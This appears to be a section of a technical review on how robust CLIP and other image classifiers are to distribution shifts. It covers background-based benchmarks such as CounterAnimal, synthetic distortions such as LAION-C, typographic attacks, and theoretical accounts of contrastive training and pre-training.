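The usual variants of ImageNet are all built around the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained models. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch collect the kinds of pictures that ImageNet's annotators excluded, and ImageNet-A keeps only photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong. A web-trained model may not share these weaknesses. Its training data may include the excluded kinds of pictures, as LAION includes renditions, and it has learned different misleading patterns from its own training images, so it fails on different photographs. A test set that is hard for an ImageNet classifier can therefore be fairly easy for CLIP, and the reverse should also hold. Several groups have looked for shifts that are hard for CLIP.

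### Animals on common and uncommon backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, introduced CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs grouped by background. They took 300 to 800 recent photographs per class from iNaturalist, checked the labels, discarded pictures in which the animal was small or largely hidden, and noted each background by hand as snow, grass, water, sky and so on. They then ran a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M on the photographs, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers. If its accuracy on an animal varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds, they put the photographs with the background on which it was most accurate into an "easy" group and those with the background on which it was least accurate into a "hard" group. The set covers 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

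The selecting model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow but 70.91% of those on grass. Its accuracy on vultures was 87.76% against the sky and 41.84% in trees. Wang and colleagues suspected that the hard backgrounds are rare in web data, so they searched LAION-5B for each animal's name and counted the backgrounds among the 100 closest matches. They found 17 polar bears on snow and one on grass. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list, although many counts are very small.

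Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard group, and they lost more accuracy than ImageNet classifiers did. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet's labels lost 10.0 points. With the same architecture, OpenAI's CLIP lost 16.5 points and a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B lost 20.0. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to the backgrounds in CounterAnimal.

These are raw drops, which tend to shrink as accuracy rises, and the ImageNet classifiers were usually more accurate on the easy group. The published scores allow a rough correction. Across the 15 ImageNet models, a straight line in logits, with slope 1.15 and intercept −0.95, predicts hard-group accuracy from easy-group accuracy to within 2 points. The last column of the table gives each model's distance from that line.

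| Model and training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 79.8 | 64.4 | 15.5 | −1 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 | 1 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 | 0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (the selecting model) | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 | −10 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 | −4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 | 2 |
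| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 | −4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 | −3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 | −2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DFN-2B | 90.8 | 80.6 | 10.2 | −4 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 at 384 pixels, DFN-5B | 90.2 | 83.7 | 6.6 | 0 |

The selecting model is 10 points below the line, but the other 27 CLIP models average only about 2 points below it, and five are slightly above. The largest shortfalls among these 27 are 5 to 6 points, in other ViT-B/32 models, which share the selecting model's architecture. So CLIP models have no robustness advantage on these backgrounds on average, but they fall below the line by much less than one would infer from the raw drops.

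The correction also changes the conclusions about model size and data quality. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the drop shrinks from 20.0 points for a ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for the much larger ViT-bigG/14. A larger training set helps less. The drop for a ViT-L/14 is 17.6 points with LAION-400M and 16.0 with LAION-2B, but only 9.4 and 10.2 with the strictly filtered DataComp-1B and DFN-2B. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend larger models and better data, and report that these conclusions also hold for effective robustness. Relative to the ImageNet line, however, the benefit nearly disappears, because size and filtering mostly make CLIP more accurate on both groups. The ViT-B/16 and the ViT-bigG/14 are both between 1 and 2 points below the line, and the ViT-L/14 trained on DFN-2B is no closer to it than the one trained on LAION-2B.

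Raw drops in accuracy can be misleading when a model starts with low accuracy. MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, two chatbots with CLIP image encoders, are an extreme case. When they had to choose among 20 likely classes, their accuracy fell by only 8.3 and 10.0 points, but they had less accuracy to lose because they correctly classified just 48% and 40% of the easy photographs.

### Selection by a CLIP model

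CounterAnimal is biased against CLIP, just as ImageNet-A is biased against ResNets, because a CLIP model chose the backgrounds. Wang and colleagues intended this because they wanted to expose CLIP's own shortcuts. To test how much the bias matters, they repeated the procedure using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to choose the backgrounds and called the result CounterAnimal-I.

The comparison reversed on CounterAnimal-I. On the original set, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 were about equally accurate on the easy half, but CLIP scored lower on the hard half (70.3% against 75.0%). On CounterAnimal-I, CLIP was behind on the easy half (81.7% against 85.1%) but slightly ahead on the hard half (67.6% against 66.6%). All 28 CLIP models are above a new line fitted to the ImageNet models' scores on CounterAnimal-I, by about 7 points on average.

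The hardest background for an animal often differed between the two models used to select the images. For ostriches, it was water for CLIP and rock for the ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that models learn different shortcuts from web data and ImageNet, which seems right. It also means that neither set can show which kind of model depends more on backgrounds in general. CLIP's advantage on CounterAnimal-I is larger than its disadvantage on CounterAnimal, which slightly favours CLIP, but the two selections may not have been equally severe. A fair test would choose backgrounds without using either kind of model, for instance by how often they occur in nature.

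Selection also exaggerates the drop for the selecting model. If you sort photographs by one model's scores and keep the extremes, you keep some of that model's accidental errors, which do not carry over to other models and may not even carry over to the same model with a different prompt. Wang and colleagues had used a single prompt template. With OpenAI's 80 templates, the selecting model's drop shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points, and they conclude that the selection had mainly overfitted the prompt. For one of the 45 classes, two other CLIP models trained on the same data even did better on the "hard" photographs than on the easy ones.

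### Backgrounds, poses and similar species

The hard photographs could also be hard for reasons other than their backgrounds. A flamingo photographed against the sky is usually flying, while one photographed against water is usually standing, so the pose changes along with the background.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested this by removing the backgrounds. Their method, OCCAM, uses a segmentation model to outline every object in a picture, replaces everything outside one outline with grey, and enlarges what remains before classifying it. If backgrounds caused the whole gap between CounterAnimal's two groups, removing them should eliminate it. For a CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap in raw accuracy shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5.

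Rubinstein and colleagues infer that the hard photographs may simply be harder by about 8 to 10 points. They emphasise another result, in which the gap fell only from 17.0 points to 15.2, but this came from AlphaCLIP, a variant that receives the outline as an extra channel and can still use the background. The version with grey backgrounds is therefore the better test, and in that version the background accounts for up to 43% of the gap. This share is uncertain because cropping also makes small animals larger. OCCAM used the correct label to choose the outline, which could have given it an unfair advantage, but a method that did not use the label left almost the same gap, 8.8 points.

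Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, attribute even less to backgrounds. They group the patches of an image into regions, block the image encoder from using each region in turn, and measure how much the similarity between the image and the class name falls. They count an error as background-driven if the regions that matter most for the wrong answer are mainly outside the animal. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, and the background-driven share of these errors was nearly the same, at 6.23% and 7.26%. Background-driven errors therefore rose from 2.0% of all easy photographs to 3.4% of all hard ones, which is about a tenth of the gap in error rate. Most of the errors, 60.4%, were confusions between similar-looking classes, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

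The two estimates are far apart, partly because they measure different things. Suppose a model's prediction depends mainly on the animal, but two similar species score almost equally and the grass in the background shifts the prediction to the wrong one. Removing the grass would correct the error, so OCCAM would attribute it to the background, whereas Agarwal and colleagues would attribute it to fine-grained confusion. Both results still indicate that a raw drop on CounterAnimal overstates how much CLIP relies on backgrounds.

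Agarwal and colleagues then built COVAR, which changes one visual factor at a time. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens. Further edits changed the object's size, viewpoint, position or orientation, bringing the total to 396,000 images. New backgrounds alone lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 by 23.8 points on average. Some classes lost almost nothing, while others lost more than 50 points. The average drop is much larger than one would expect from the analysis of CounterAnimal, but COVAR's settings are much stranger than CounterAnimal's, and the editing model may have altered some of the objects.

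Beyond the new backgrounds, changes to the viewpoint and the object's size lowered accuracy the most. Across 18 web-trained models, accuracy averaged 59% on the pictures with new backgrounds, 30% when the viewpoint also changed, and 31% when the object's size also changed. Mirroring the picture or moving the object made little difference. Resizing the object also made the models rely more on its surroundings. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the share of background-driven errors rose from 17.1% to 30.1% with resizing, but was 16.7% with a new viewpoint.

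COVAR compares raw accuracy and includes no ImageNet-trained classifier, so it shows which conditions lower CLIP's accuracy but not whether other models handle them better. CLIP's sensitivity to viewpoint is compatible with its large lead on ObjectNet, which also varies the viewpoint, because a model can be far better than a ResNet-101 at recognising rotated objects and still lose half its accuracy when they rotate.

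In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) tested 51 zero-shot CLIP models, 32 fine-tuned ones and 127 ImageNet models on ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet's validation photographs by visual factors such as pose, colour and size. They measured a special kind of effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the photographs with a given factor beyond what its accuracy on the whole set predicts.

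By this measure, zero-shot CLIP did better than the other models on six of ten factors: unusual shape, colour, texture or subcategory, and objects that are smaller or larger than usual. It did worse on pose and on partly visible objects, and about the same on backgrounds. The background result is consistent with the small deficit on CounterAnimal after correction, and the weakness on pose is consistent with COVAR. The advantage on smaller objects doesn't contradict COVAR, because CLIP can lose a lot of accuracy on small objects while other models lose more.

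CLIP's wins on six of the ten factors do not make it more robust overall. Each model's accuracy on a factor is judged against its own average on the same photographs, so above-average accuracy on some factors has to come with below-average accuracy on others. The measure describes where a model's errors are concentrated. Shi and colleagues' objection has less force here than against the usual comparisons, because both accuracies come from ImageNet's photographs and a general handicap for web-trained models on those photographs affects both.

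The factors CLIP handles well also depend on its training data. Models trained on LAION were more robust to unusual shapes than models trained on OpenAI's data, but less robust to unusual poses and backgrounds. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs all followed the same trend, much as models in the training experiments followed one trend for each web source, whatever the dataset size.

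Tu and colleagues also tested models on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Zero-shot CLIP models classified these by shape more often than the other groups of models did, including others trained on more data than ImageNet contains. Fine-tuning on ImageNet removed most of this difference, and removed more of it at higher resolution. For a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION, the share of shape-based decisions was 0.47 after fine-tuning at 224 pixels and 0.41 at 336 pixels, with the same ImageNet accuracy. A preference for shape should help with sketches, which have little texture, so its decline fits the loss of accuracy on sketches after fine-tuning, though it doesn't show which causes the other.

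### Distortions that are rare on the web

Another approach is to test models on images so artificial that even LAION should contain hardly any like them. For years the standard test of artificial changes was ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, simulated weather and compression to ImageNet's photographs at five strengths. But blurred and badly compressed images are common on the web, so a web-trained model was probably trained on similar ones.

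Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed six stranger distortions, again at five strengths:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another picture of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts horizontal bands and colour channels sideways.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture from short, slightly bent strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
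- Stickers covers it with small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

They applied these to photographs from 285 ImageNet classes, which they merged into 16 broad ones such as dog, boat and chair so that people could take the test too. Using 273 photographs per broad class produced 131,040 images.

The LAION-C paper gives three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from LAION's images than ImageNet-C is. First, a search of LAION easily turned up pictures resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions. Second, current models do well on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, but their performance varies widely on LAION-C. Third, the paper reports the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two image collections. Measured on the features of a CLIP-trained encoder, this distance is about 70 between LAION and LAION-C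 and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

The second argument is the weakest, because a distortion can make images hard to classify just by destroying information. At the highest strength, stickers hide about 92% of the object. Li and colleagues partly answer this by fine-tuning a model on the distortions, which raised its accuracy from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. Much of the information therefore survives. The other two arguments concern LAION more directly, but they show only that LAION-C is more unusual than ImageNet-C. Photo mosaics and glitch art exist online, and nobody has counted them in LAION.

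The table gives raw accuracy for some of the models. The comparison does not test zero-shot CLIP, because all the CLIP models in it had been fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| Model | Training before fine-tuning | ImageNet (%) | LAION-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | Filling in hidden parts of 30 million images | 89.8 | 67.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, OpenAI's data | 88.3 | 57.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | CLIP, LAION-2B | 88.6 | 57.3 |
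| BEiT-v2-L | Filling in hidden parts of ImageNet's images | 87.4 | 47.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels of the larger ImageNet-21K | 85.5 | 47.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP, LAION-2B | 85.4 | 36.4 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | None (ImageNet labels only) | 82.3 | 33.2 |
| ResNet-50 | None (ImageNet labels only) | 81.2 | 19.9 |

Li and colleagues do not compute effective robustness, but some of their models have similar enough ImageNet accuracy to compare directly. The ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-21K's labels beats the CLIP ViT-B/32 by almost 11 points on LAION-C, though their ImageNet scores differ by only 0.1 points. Part of this gap may come from the ViT-B/32's coarser patches. Among the larger models, CLIP is 10 points ahead of BEiT-v2-L and 10 points behind EVA-G. So on these distortions, unlike on renditions, CLIP training has no consistent advantage that remains after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reduces CLIP's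 effective robustness on the usual variants too, so zero-shot models might do better on LAION-C relative to their ImageNet accuracy, which would be easy to test.

Nineteen students took the same test in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds per picture. They averaged 47.0%, and the best student scored 55.2%, below the four best models. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2% on part of the set. The best student and the best model had similar scores on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines. The models' lead comes from the other three distortions, especially the checkerboard, where the best model scored 98.6% and the best student 63.4%, and the geometric shapes, where they scored 81.0% and 40.4%.

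Li and colleagues see this as a turning point because people used to far outperform models on distorted pictures. But people and models made different mistakes, and on pictures covered in stickers, some models apparently relied on the background that was still visible. CounterAnimal penalises this kind of shortcut, such as naming a hidden bird from the visible sky.

### Older corruptions and attacks

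The earlier benchmark, ImageNet-C, still matters for the comparison with ImageNet classifiers, since CLIP seems to do badly on it. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* tests CLIP models on seven natural shifts, three synthetic shifts and a range of attacks. On the natural shifts, the models showed the gains in effective robustness that Radford and colleagues reported. On the synthetic shifts and attacks, the paper finds that their accuracy averages 11.8 points below that of standard ImageNet models, and it concludes that CLIP is not robust to either.

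This conclusion is based on raw accuracy. The paper compares each CLIP model with a standard model of similar architecture, and the standard models score 15 to 16 points higher on unmodified ImageNet photographs. The table gives the averages over ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions. For the predicted scores, we assume that the baseline fit has a slope of 1 on the logit scale and passes through the standard model of each pair.

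| Architecture | Standard: ImageNet (%) | Standard: ImageNet-C (%) | CLIP: ImageNet (%) | CLIP: ImageNet-C (%) | Predicted for CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 39.2 | 59.9 | 26.7 | 23.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4 | 44.1 | 62.3 | 32.1 | 27.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.7 | 50.8 | 63.4 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.2 | 60.1 | 68.4 | 43.9 | 38.0 |

CLIP scores 10 to 16 points lower on the corrupted photographs but 4 to 8 points higher than its lower starting accuracy predicts. This surplus is not good evidence of robustness, because it is small, the prediction relies on an assumed slope, and a less accurate model can appear robust for the wrong reasons, as the guessing example showed. The figures also do not show that CLIP is especially weak to corruption. The paper notes that effective robustness on these tests is comparable for the two kinds of model and that the loss is in relative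 robustness, the difference in raw accuracy.

The standard model is still the better choice for classifying noisy ImageNet-like photographs. CLIP's predictions are also less stable. On ImageNet-P, which contains short sequences of a picture changing slightly from frame to frame, CLIP's predicted class changed about twice as often as the standard model's. Less accurate models tend to be less stable, so this difference too is not due to robustness alone.

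Stylized ImageNet uses an algorithm to apply artistic styles to photographs. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 25.8% on it and the standard ViT-B/16 scored 36.4%, whereas on ImageNet-R CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 77.8% and the standard model 50.9%. With the same rough baseline, CLIP's surplus on Stylized ImageNet ranges from almost nothing for the ViT-B/32 to 7 points for the ViT-B/16. Training on drawings and paintings made by people seems to help much less with photographs restyled by an algorithm, as one would expect if much of the gain on renditions comes from similar pictures in the training data.

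When attackers had full access to the model, their attacks often reduced accuracy to nearly zero for both kinds of model. When they could only observe the model's outputs, CLIP ViT-B/16 kept about 43% accuracy and the standard model about 76%. The paper again finds comparable effective robustness on average across the common attacks.

Misleading text is the exception. On ImageNet photographs with the name of a wrong class written on them, the standard ViT-B/16 scored 80.1%, only 4 points below its normal accuracy, while CLIP ViT-B/16 fell from 68.4% to 45.6%. CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder fell from 59.9% to 22.6%, and in 40% of cases it chose the class written on the picture, which the standard ResNet-50 almost never did. With losses this large, no plausible baseline would give CLIP positive effective robustness. The weakness probably arises because web images often contain words that also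 appear in their captions, so a model trained to match the two learns to read the text in images.

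## Theory and measurements inside the models

The training experiments traced CLIP's effective robustness to its training images and found no separate benefit from captions. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) dispute the second finding in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*. They prove that, in a simplified version of CLIP, the contrastive loss and detailed captions can make the model rely less on misleading patterns.

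### How detailed captions could help

In their model, every image-caption pair starts from a list of features, such as "cow" and "grass". The image and the caption are linear transformations of that list plus noise, and both encoders are linear too. After contrastive training, the similarity between an image with features u and a text with features v is approximately

similarity(u, v) ≈ Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼ,

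where Cᵢⱼ measures how strongly feature i in the training images goes together with feature j in their captions. The model classifies an image by comparing it with a prompt for each class, which contains the average features of that class in the real world.

In the first of two examples, cows usually stand on grass. There are two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. The core feature, the animal, has mean y and a variance σ² of at least 1, because cows differ in appearance. The spurious feature, the background, hardly varies. It matches the class in a share p of the training images, with p close to 1, but is unrelated to the class in the test images. The similarity between an image and the prompt for class y′ is then about

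y′ · [(1 + σ²) · core + (2p − 1) · spurious].

The contrastive model gives the core feature more weight when that feature varies more. The loss contrasts each cow with the captions of other cows, so the model has to learn how cows differ. An ordinary classifier relies more on the background because it is the steadier clue to the label. With σ = 1, the contrastive model correctly classifies at least 81% of the test images and at least 69% of those with a misleading background, while the classifier gets at most 67% and 33%. The classifier is more accurate on images like the training ones, at about 99% against 93%, so the contrastive model's advantage under shift is effective robustness.

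The second example concerns features that several classes share. Pictures labelled "tree" mostly show green leaves, so a classifier may treat green as part of being a tree. Pictures of wolves may have bare trees in the background. If the captions mention them, the contrastive model learns that trees need not be green, while a classifier sees only the label "wolf". Suppose there are 2m classes, the spurious features are α times as strong as the core ones, and features reappear in other classes at a fraction β of their usual strength. The contrastive model then classifies every test image correctly if

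β²m > α²(1 + β)/(1 − β) − 1 + β².

For α = 10 and β = 1/3, Xue and colleagues show that a supervised classifier has at most 60% accuracy. With the same values, the condition becomes m > 1,792, or more than 3,500 classes. With 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, another of their theorems limits the contrastive model to 50% accuracy. The second mechanism therefore needs a lot of overlap between classes, and it is unclear whether real data have enough.

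Both results assume that captions mention everything in the image. If the captions in the first example contain only "cow" or "grass", without describing the animal, the weight on the core feature falls from 1 + σ² to 1. Accuracy on images with a misleading background then drops from 69% to 50%. Describing the grass in more detail makes no difference. In the second example, accuracy cannot exceed 50% if captions mention the other features too rarely. Xue and colleagues conclude that captions consisting only of the label bring no gain in robustness. The second example supports this conclusion, but the first does not, because label-only captions would still give about 74% accuracy over all test images there, above the classifier's limit.

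Xue and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, where low digits almost always had blue backgrounds and high digits had red ones. They used vectors as simulated captions. On images with randomly coloured backgrounds, contrastive training worked better than training a classifier when the captions identified the exact digit. Whether the captions identified the exact shade of the background made little difference.

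Their tests on real photographs are harder to interpret. They trained small networks on top of OpenAI's frozen CLIP encoders, using COCO and about 300,000 images from Conceptual Captions. Among networks equally accurate on photographs from the training source, those trained with CLIP's loss did better on ImageNet and its five variants than those trained on labels. Replacing the captions with labels reduced this advantage. Both kinds of network had the same training images and a matching ID test set, so the mismatch that Shi and colleagues identified cannot explain the difference.

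However, the frozen encoders had already learned from 400 million captioned images, so these tests mainly compare ways of adapting an existing CLIP model. The networks trained with CLIP's loss were also less accurate than the classifiers on the ID test set and only about as accurate on OOD data, and low ID accuracy can inflate effective robustness, as the guessing example showed. Xue and colleagues also trained whole CLIP models from scratch. These became less robust when the loss no longer contrasted images with captions from the same class, but the same change had no clear effect in the small networks.

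### Caption detail and the ImageNet-Captions result

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* found CLIP no more robust than a classifier trained on the same ImageNet photographs. A lack of detail in the captions could reconcile this result with the theory. The Flickr text in that experiment names the objects but seldom describes them, so the theory predicts little benefit from it.

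This does not show that detailed captions explain the gains of the released models. YFCC's captions also come from Flickr, yet training on YFCC produced nearly the same gain with and without a text encoder. If vague captions cannot help, the images must have produced the gain in both cases. Detailed captions might still add to it. To test this directly, researchers could write full descriptions of ImageNet's photographs, train CLIP on the pairs and see whether it rises above the line.

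The theory also covers only shifts in which familiar features appear in new combinations. It cannot explain how a model would recognise sketches without having seen any. CounterAnimal is closer to the cow example. On average, CLIP models had no advantage on backgrounds where a CLIP model had performed poorly, so contrastive training does not reliably prevent backgrounds from misleading a model.

### Why mixed sources give intermediate robustness

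Nguyen and colleagues offer a theory without captions, which explains why a model trained on two web sources falls between the lines for each. It has two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and each input is yθ plus noise, where the vector θ separates the classes in the training source. A linear classifier learns a noisy estimate of θ. A test set has its own separating vector θₜ and its own signal-to-noise ratio, whose square root is ρₜ. If the numbers of examples and dimensions grow in proportion, accuracy on the probit scale approaches

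Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = cos(θₜ, θ) · ρₜ · q.

The factor q contains everything specific to the training run, such as the number of examples and the randomness of the algorithm. It is the same for every test set, so it cancels when we divide OOD accuracy by ID accuracy, both on the probit scale. The resulting slope is

[cos(θ_OOD, θ) · ρ_OOD] / [cos(θ_ID, θ) · ρ_ID].

More data from the same source therefore moves a model along its line, and only a different source changes the slope. A source's line is steeper the more its θ points towards the OOD test set's vector relative to the ID test set's. This formalizes the idea that robustness comes from resemblance between training and test images.

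Mixing two sources averages their vectors. Suppose, as an invented example, that two sources have vectors of equal length and that the test sets are equally noisy. The first source has a cosine of 0.6 with the ID vector and 0.3 with the OOD vector, so its slope is 0.5. The second has cosines of 0.4 and 0.36, so its slope is 0.9. An equal mixture has a slope of (0.3 + 0.36) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.66. Mixtures in other proportions also have slopes between 0.5 and 0.9, so none has a higher slope than the second source alone.

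Nguyen and colleagues also prove that filtering training data with an existing, more robust model can raise the slope. If examples that agree better with the filter model are more likely to be kept, the new slope is higher than that of the unfiltered data but no higher than the filter model's own. LAION's makers discarded image-text pairs that an OpenAI CLIP model scored below 0.3 for similarity, so some of LAION's robustness may come from that model. The theorem applies only if the CLIP model had a steeper line than unfiltered web data would give, which Nguyen and colleagues did not test.

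A linear classifier has to compromise between sources because it uses the same vector for every input. A deep network could in principle process photographs and sketches differently and keep the strengths of both sources. The theory does not explain why the CLIP models in the experiments also compromised between sources.

### What pre-training can and cannot repair

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, study models that start from pre-trained weights and then learn from a new labelled dataset. They prove their central result for logistic regression. Suppose the new training inputs all lie in a subspace W, for instance because none of the photographs was taken at night. Every gradient step is a weighted sum of those inputs, so it cannot change the part of the weights perpendicular to W. Training from initial weights w₀ ends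 at

ŵ = w* + P w₀,

where w* depends only on the new dataset and P projects onto the directions perpendicular to W. For inputs inside W, every starting point leads to the same predictions, so pre-training cannot correct a bias in the new data. For inputs outside W, the pre-trained weights still matter and may help.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. If most cats in the training photographs are indoors and most dogs outdoors, a test set with the proportions reversed is "in-support", because each test photograph could have come from the training data. A test set of night photographs is "out-of-support" if all the training photographs show daylight. They propose as a rule of thumb that pre-training helps only with out-of-support shifts.

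They checked the rule on altered versions of ImageNet with two pre-trained vision transformers, one of them from CLIP. In one test, a colour tint that had partly predicted the class during fine-tuning was random in the test images. In another, common and rare classes swapped frequencies. Pre-training gave almost no effective robustness in either case, but it gave a substantial amount when the test images were upside down or had tints absent from the fine-tuning data.

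For natural shifts, they compared 55 pre-trained and fine-tuned models with a line fitted to 78 models trained from scratch. They then used a separate classifier to pick out the images in each ImageNet variant that could pass for ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, effective robustness was small on these images and much larger on the rest, even after an adjustment for difficulty. The classifier picked out only 162 sketches and 588 renditions, so the estimates for those groups are rough. On ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet, no model's effective robustness exceeded 1.80 points. This agrees with the small effective robustness that CLIP kept on ImageNetV2 after Radford and colleagues fitted a new classifier to ImageNet's labels.

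The rule does not apply directly to zero-shot CLIP, which has not had this second stage of training. A zero-shot model cannot learn ImageNet's biases from ImageNet's labels, although it can learn biases from its web data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why averaging a zero-shot model with its fine-tuned version can help even where dataset bias is the main problem. Their results are also compatible with Xue and colleagues' theory, which predicts that training on labels brings back reliance on misleading features.

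An experiment on classifying hair colour illustrates the rule. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. Fine-tuning CLIP on the whole collection gave little effective robustness, measured by accuracy on the combination of sex and hair colour that the model classified least accurately. Fine-tuning on just 64 pictures worked much better. The set contained 32 photographs of women and a copy of each with the hair colour changed, so that only hair colour predicted the label. Pre-training helped the model extend what it had learned from women to men, but removing the bias required the edited pictures.

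### Outlier features and concepts in image encoders

Crabbé and colleagues looked for differences inside 39 trained image encoders: 16 CLIP encoders trained on web data, the same 16 after fine-tuning on ImageNet, four classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels, and three CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions. They measured the most robustness in the web-trained encoders before fine-tuning, and no effective robustness in the four classifiers or the ImageNet-Captions models.

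They first examined the vector that each encoder produces for an image. An outlier feature is a component of this vector that is far larger than the average component. To detect such features, they computed the kurtosis of each vector h with d components, mean μ and standard deviation s:

kurtosis(h) = (1/d) Σᵢ [(hᵢ − μ) / s]⁴.

Kurtosis uses the fourth power of each component's deviation from the mean, so extreme components have a very large influence on it. Normally distributed components have a kurtosis of 3, while a 512-component vector with only one nonzero component has a kurtosis of about 510. Crabbé and colleagues averaged the kurtosis over ImageNet's test images and took values far above 3 as evidence of outlier features.

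Most of the web-trained CLIP encoders had such values. The ImageNet classifiers and the ImageNet-Captions models were close to 3. Two CoCa models, related image-text models trained on LAION-2B, had values of 12.0 and 15.5, which fell to 3.6 and 4.6 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuned CLIP encoders also lost their outlier features, although they typically kept about half their effective robustness. Outlier features may therefore indicate robustness, but a model without them can still be robust.

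The second measurement counts the concepts that an encoder represents, using Broden, a collection of images labelled with objects, scenes, textures and other concepts. For each direction in the encoder's vector space, Crabbé and colleagues ranked the images by how strongly their vectors pointed in that direction. They counted a concept if at least one direction ranked the images showing it above the others with an average precision of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect ranking. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 represented 689 concepts before fine-tuning and 557 afterwards. The same architecture trained on ImageNet's labels represented 559.

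In an earlier version of their paper, Crabbé and colleagues presented the number of concepts a model represents as a second sign of robustness. But the ImageNet-Captions models also represented many concepts and were not robust. The researchers now suspect that training with text increases the count. This fits Santurkar and colleagues' finding that captions can improve a model's features, though better features need not raise effective robustness.

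The case for outlier features depends on the same few control models. All seven encoders without effective robustness were trained only on ImageNet photographs, and the three CLIP models among them share one architecture and differ only in how much of the Flickr text they used. Outlier features could therefore be a by-product of training on web data. Crabbé and colleagues also averaged the weights of zero-shot and fine-tuned models in different proportions and found that kurtosis and effective robustness followed similar trends. This adds little support for outlier features, because the concept count followed a similar trend too, and they reject it as a sign of robustness.

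This study also measures effective robustness against ImageNet alone. Adding YFCC as a second reference, as Shi and colleagues did in their re-analysis, would leave almost no difference in robustness for outlier features to indicate. The CLIP models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained without renditions could provide a better test, because they learned from web images but lost most of their advantage on sketches. If their encoders still had outlier features, those features would indicate web training rather than robustness to sketches.
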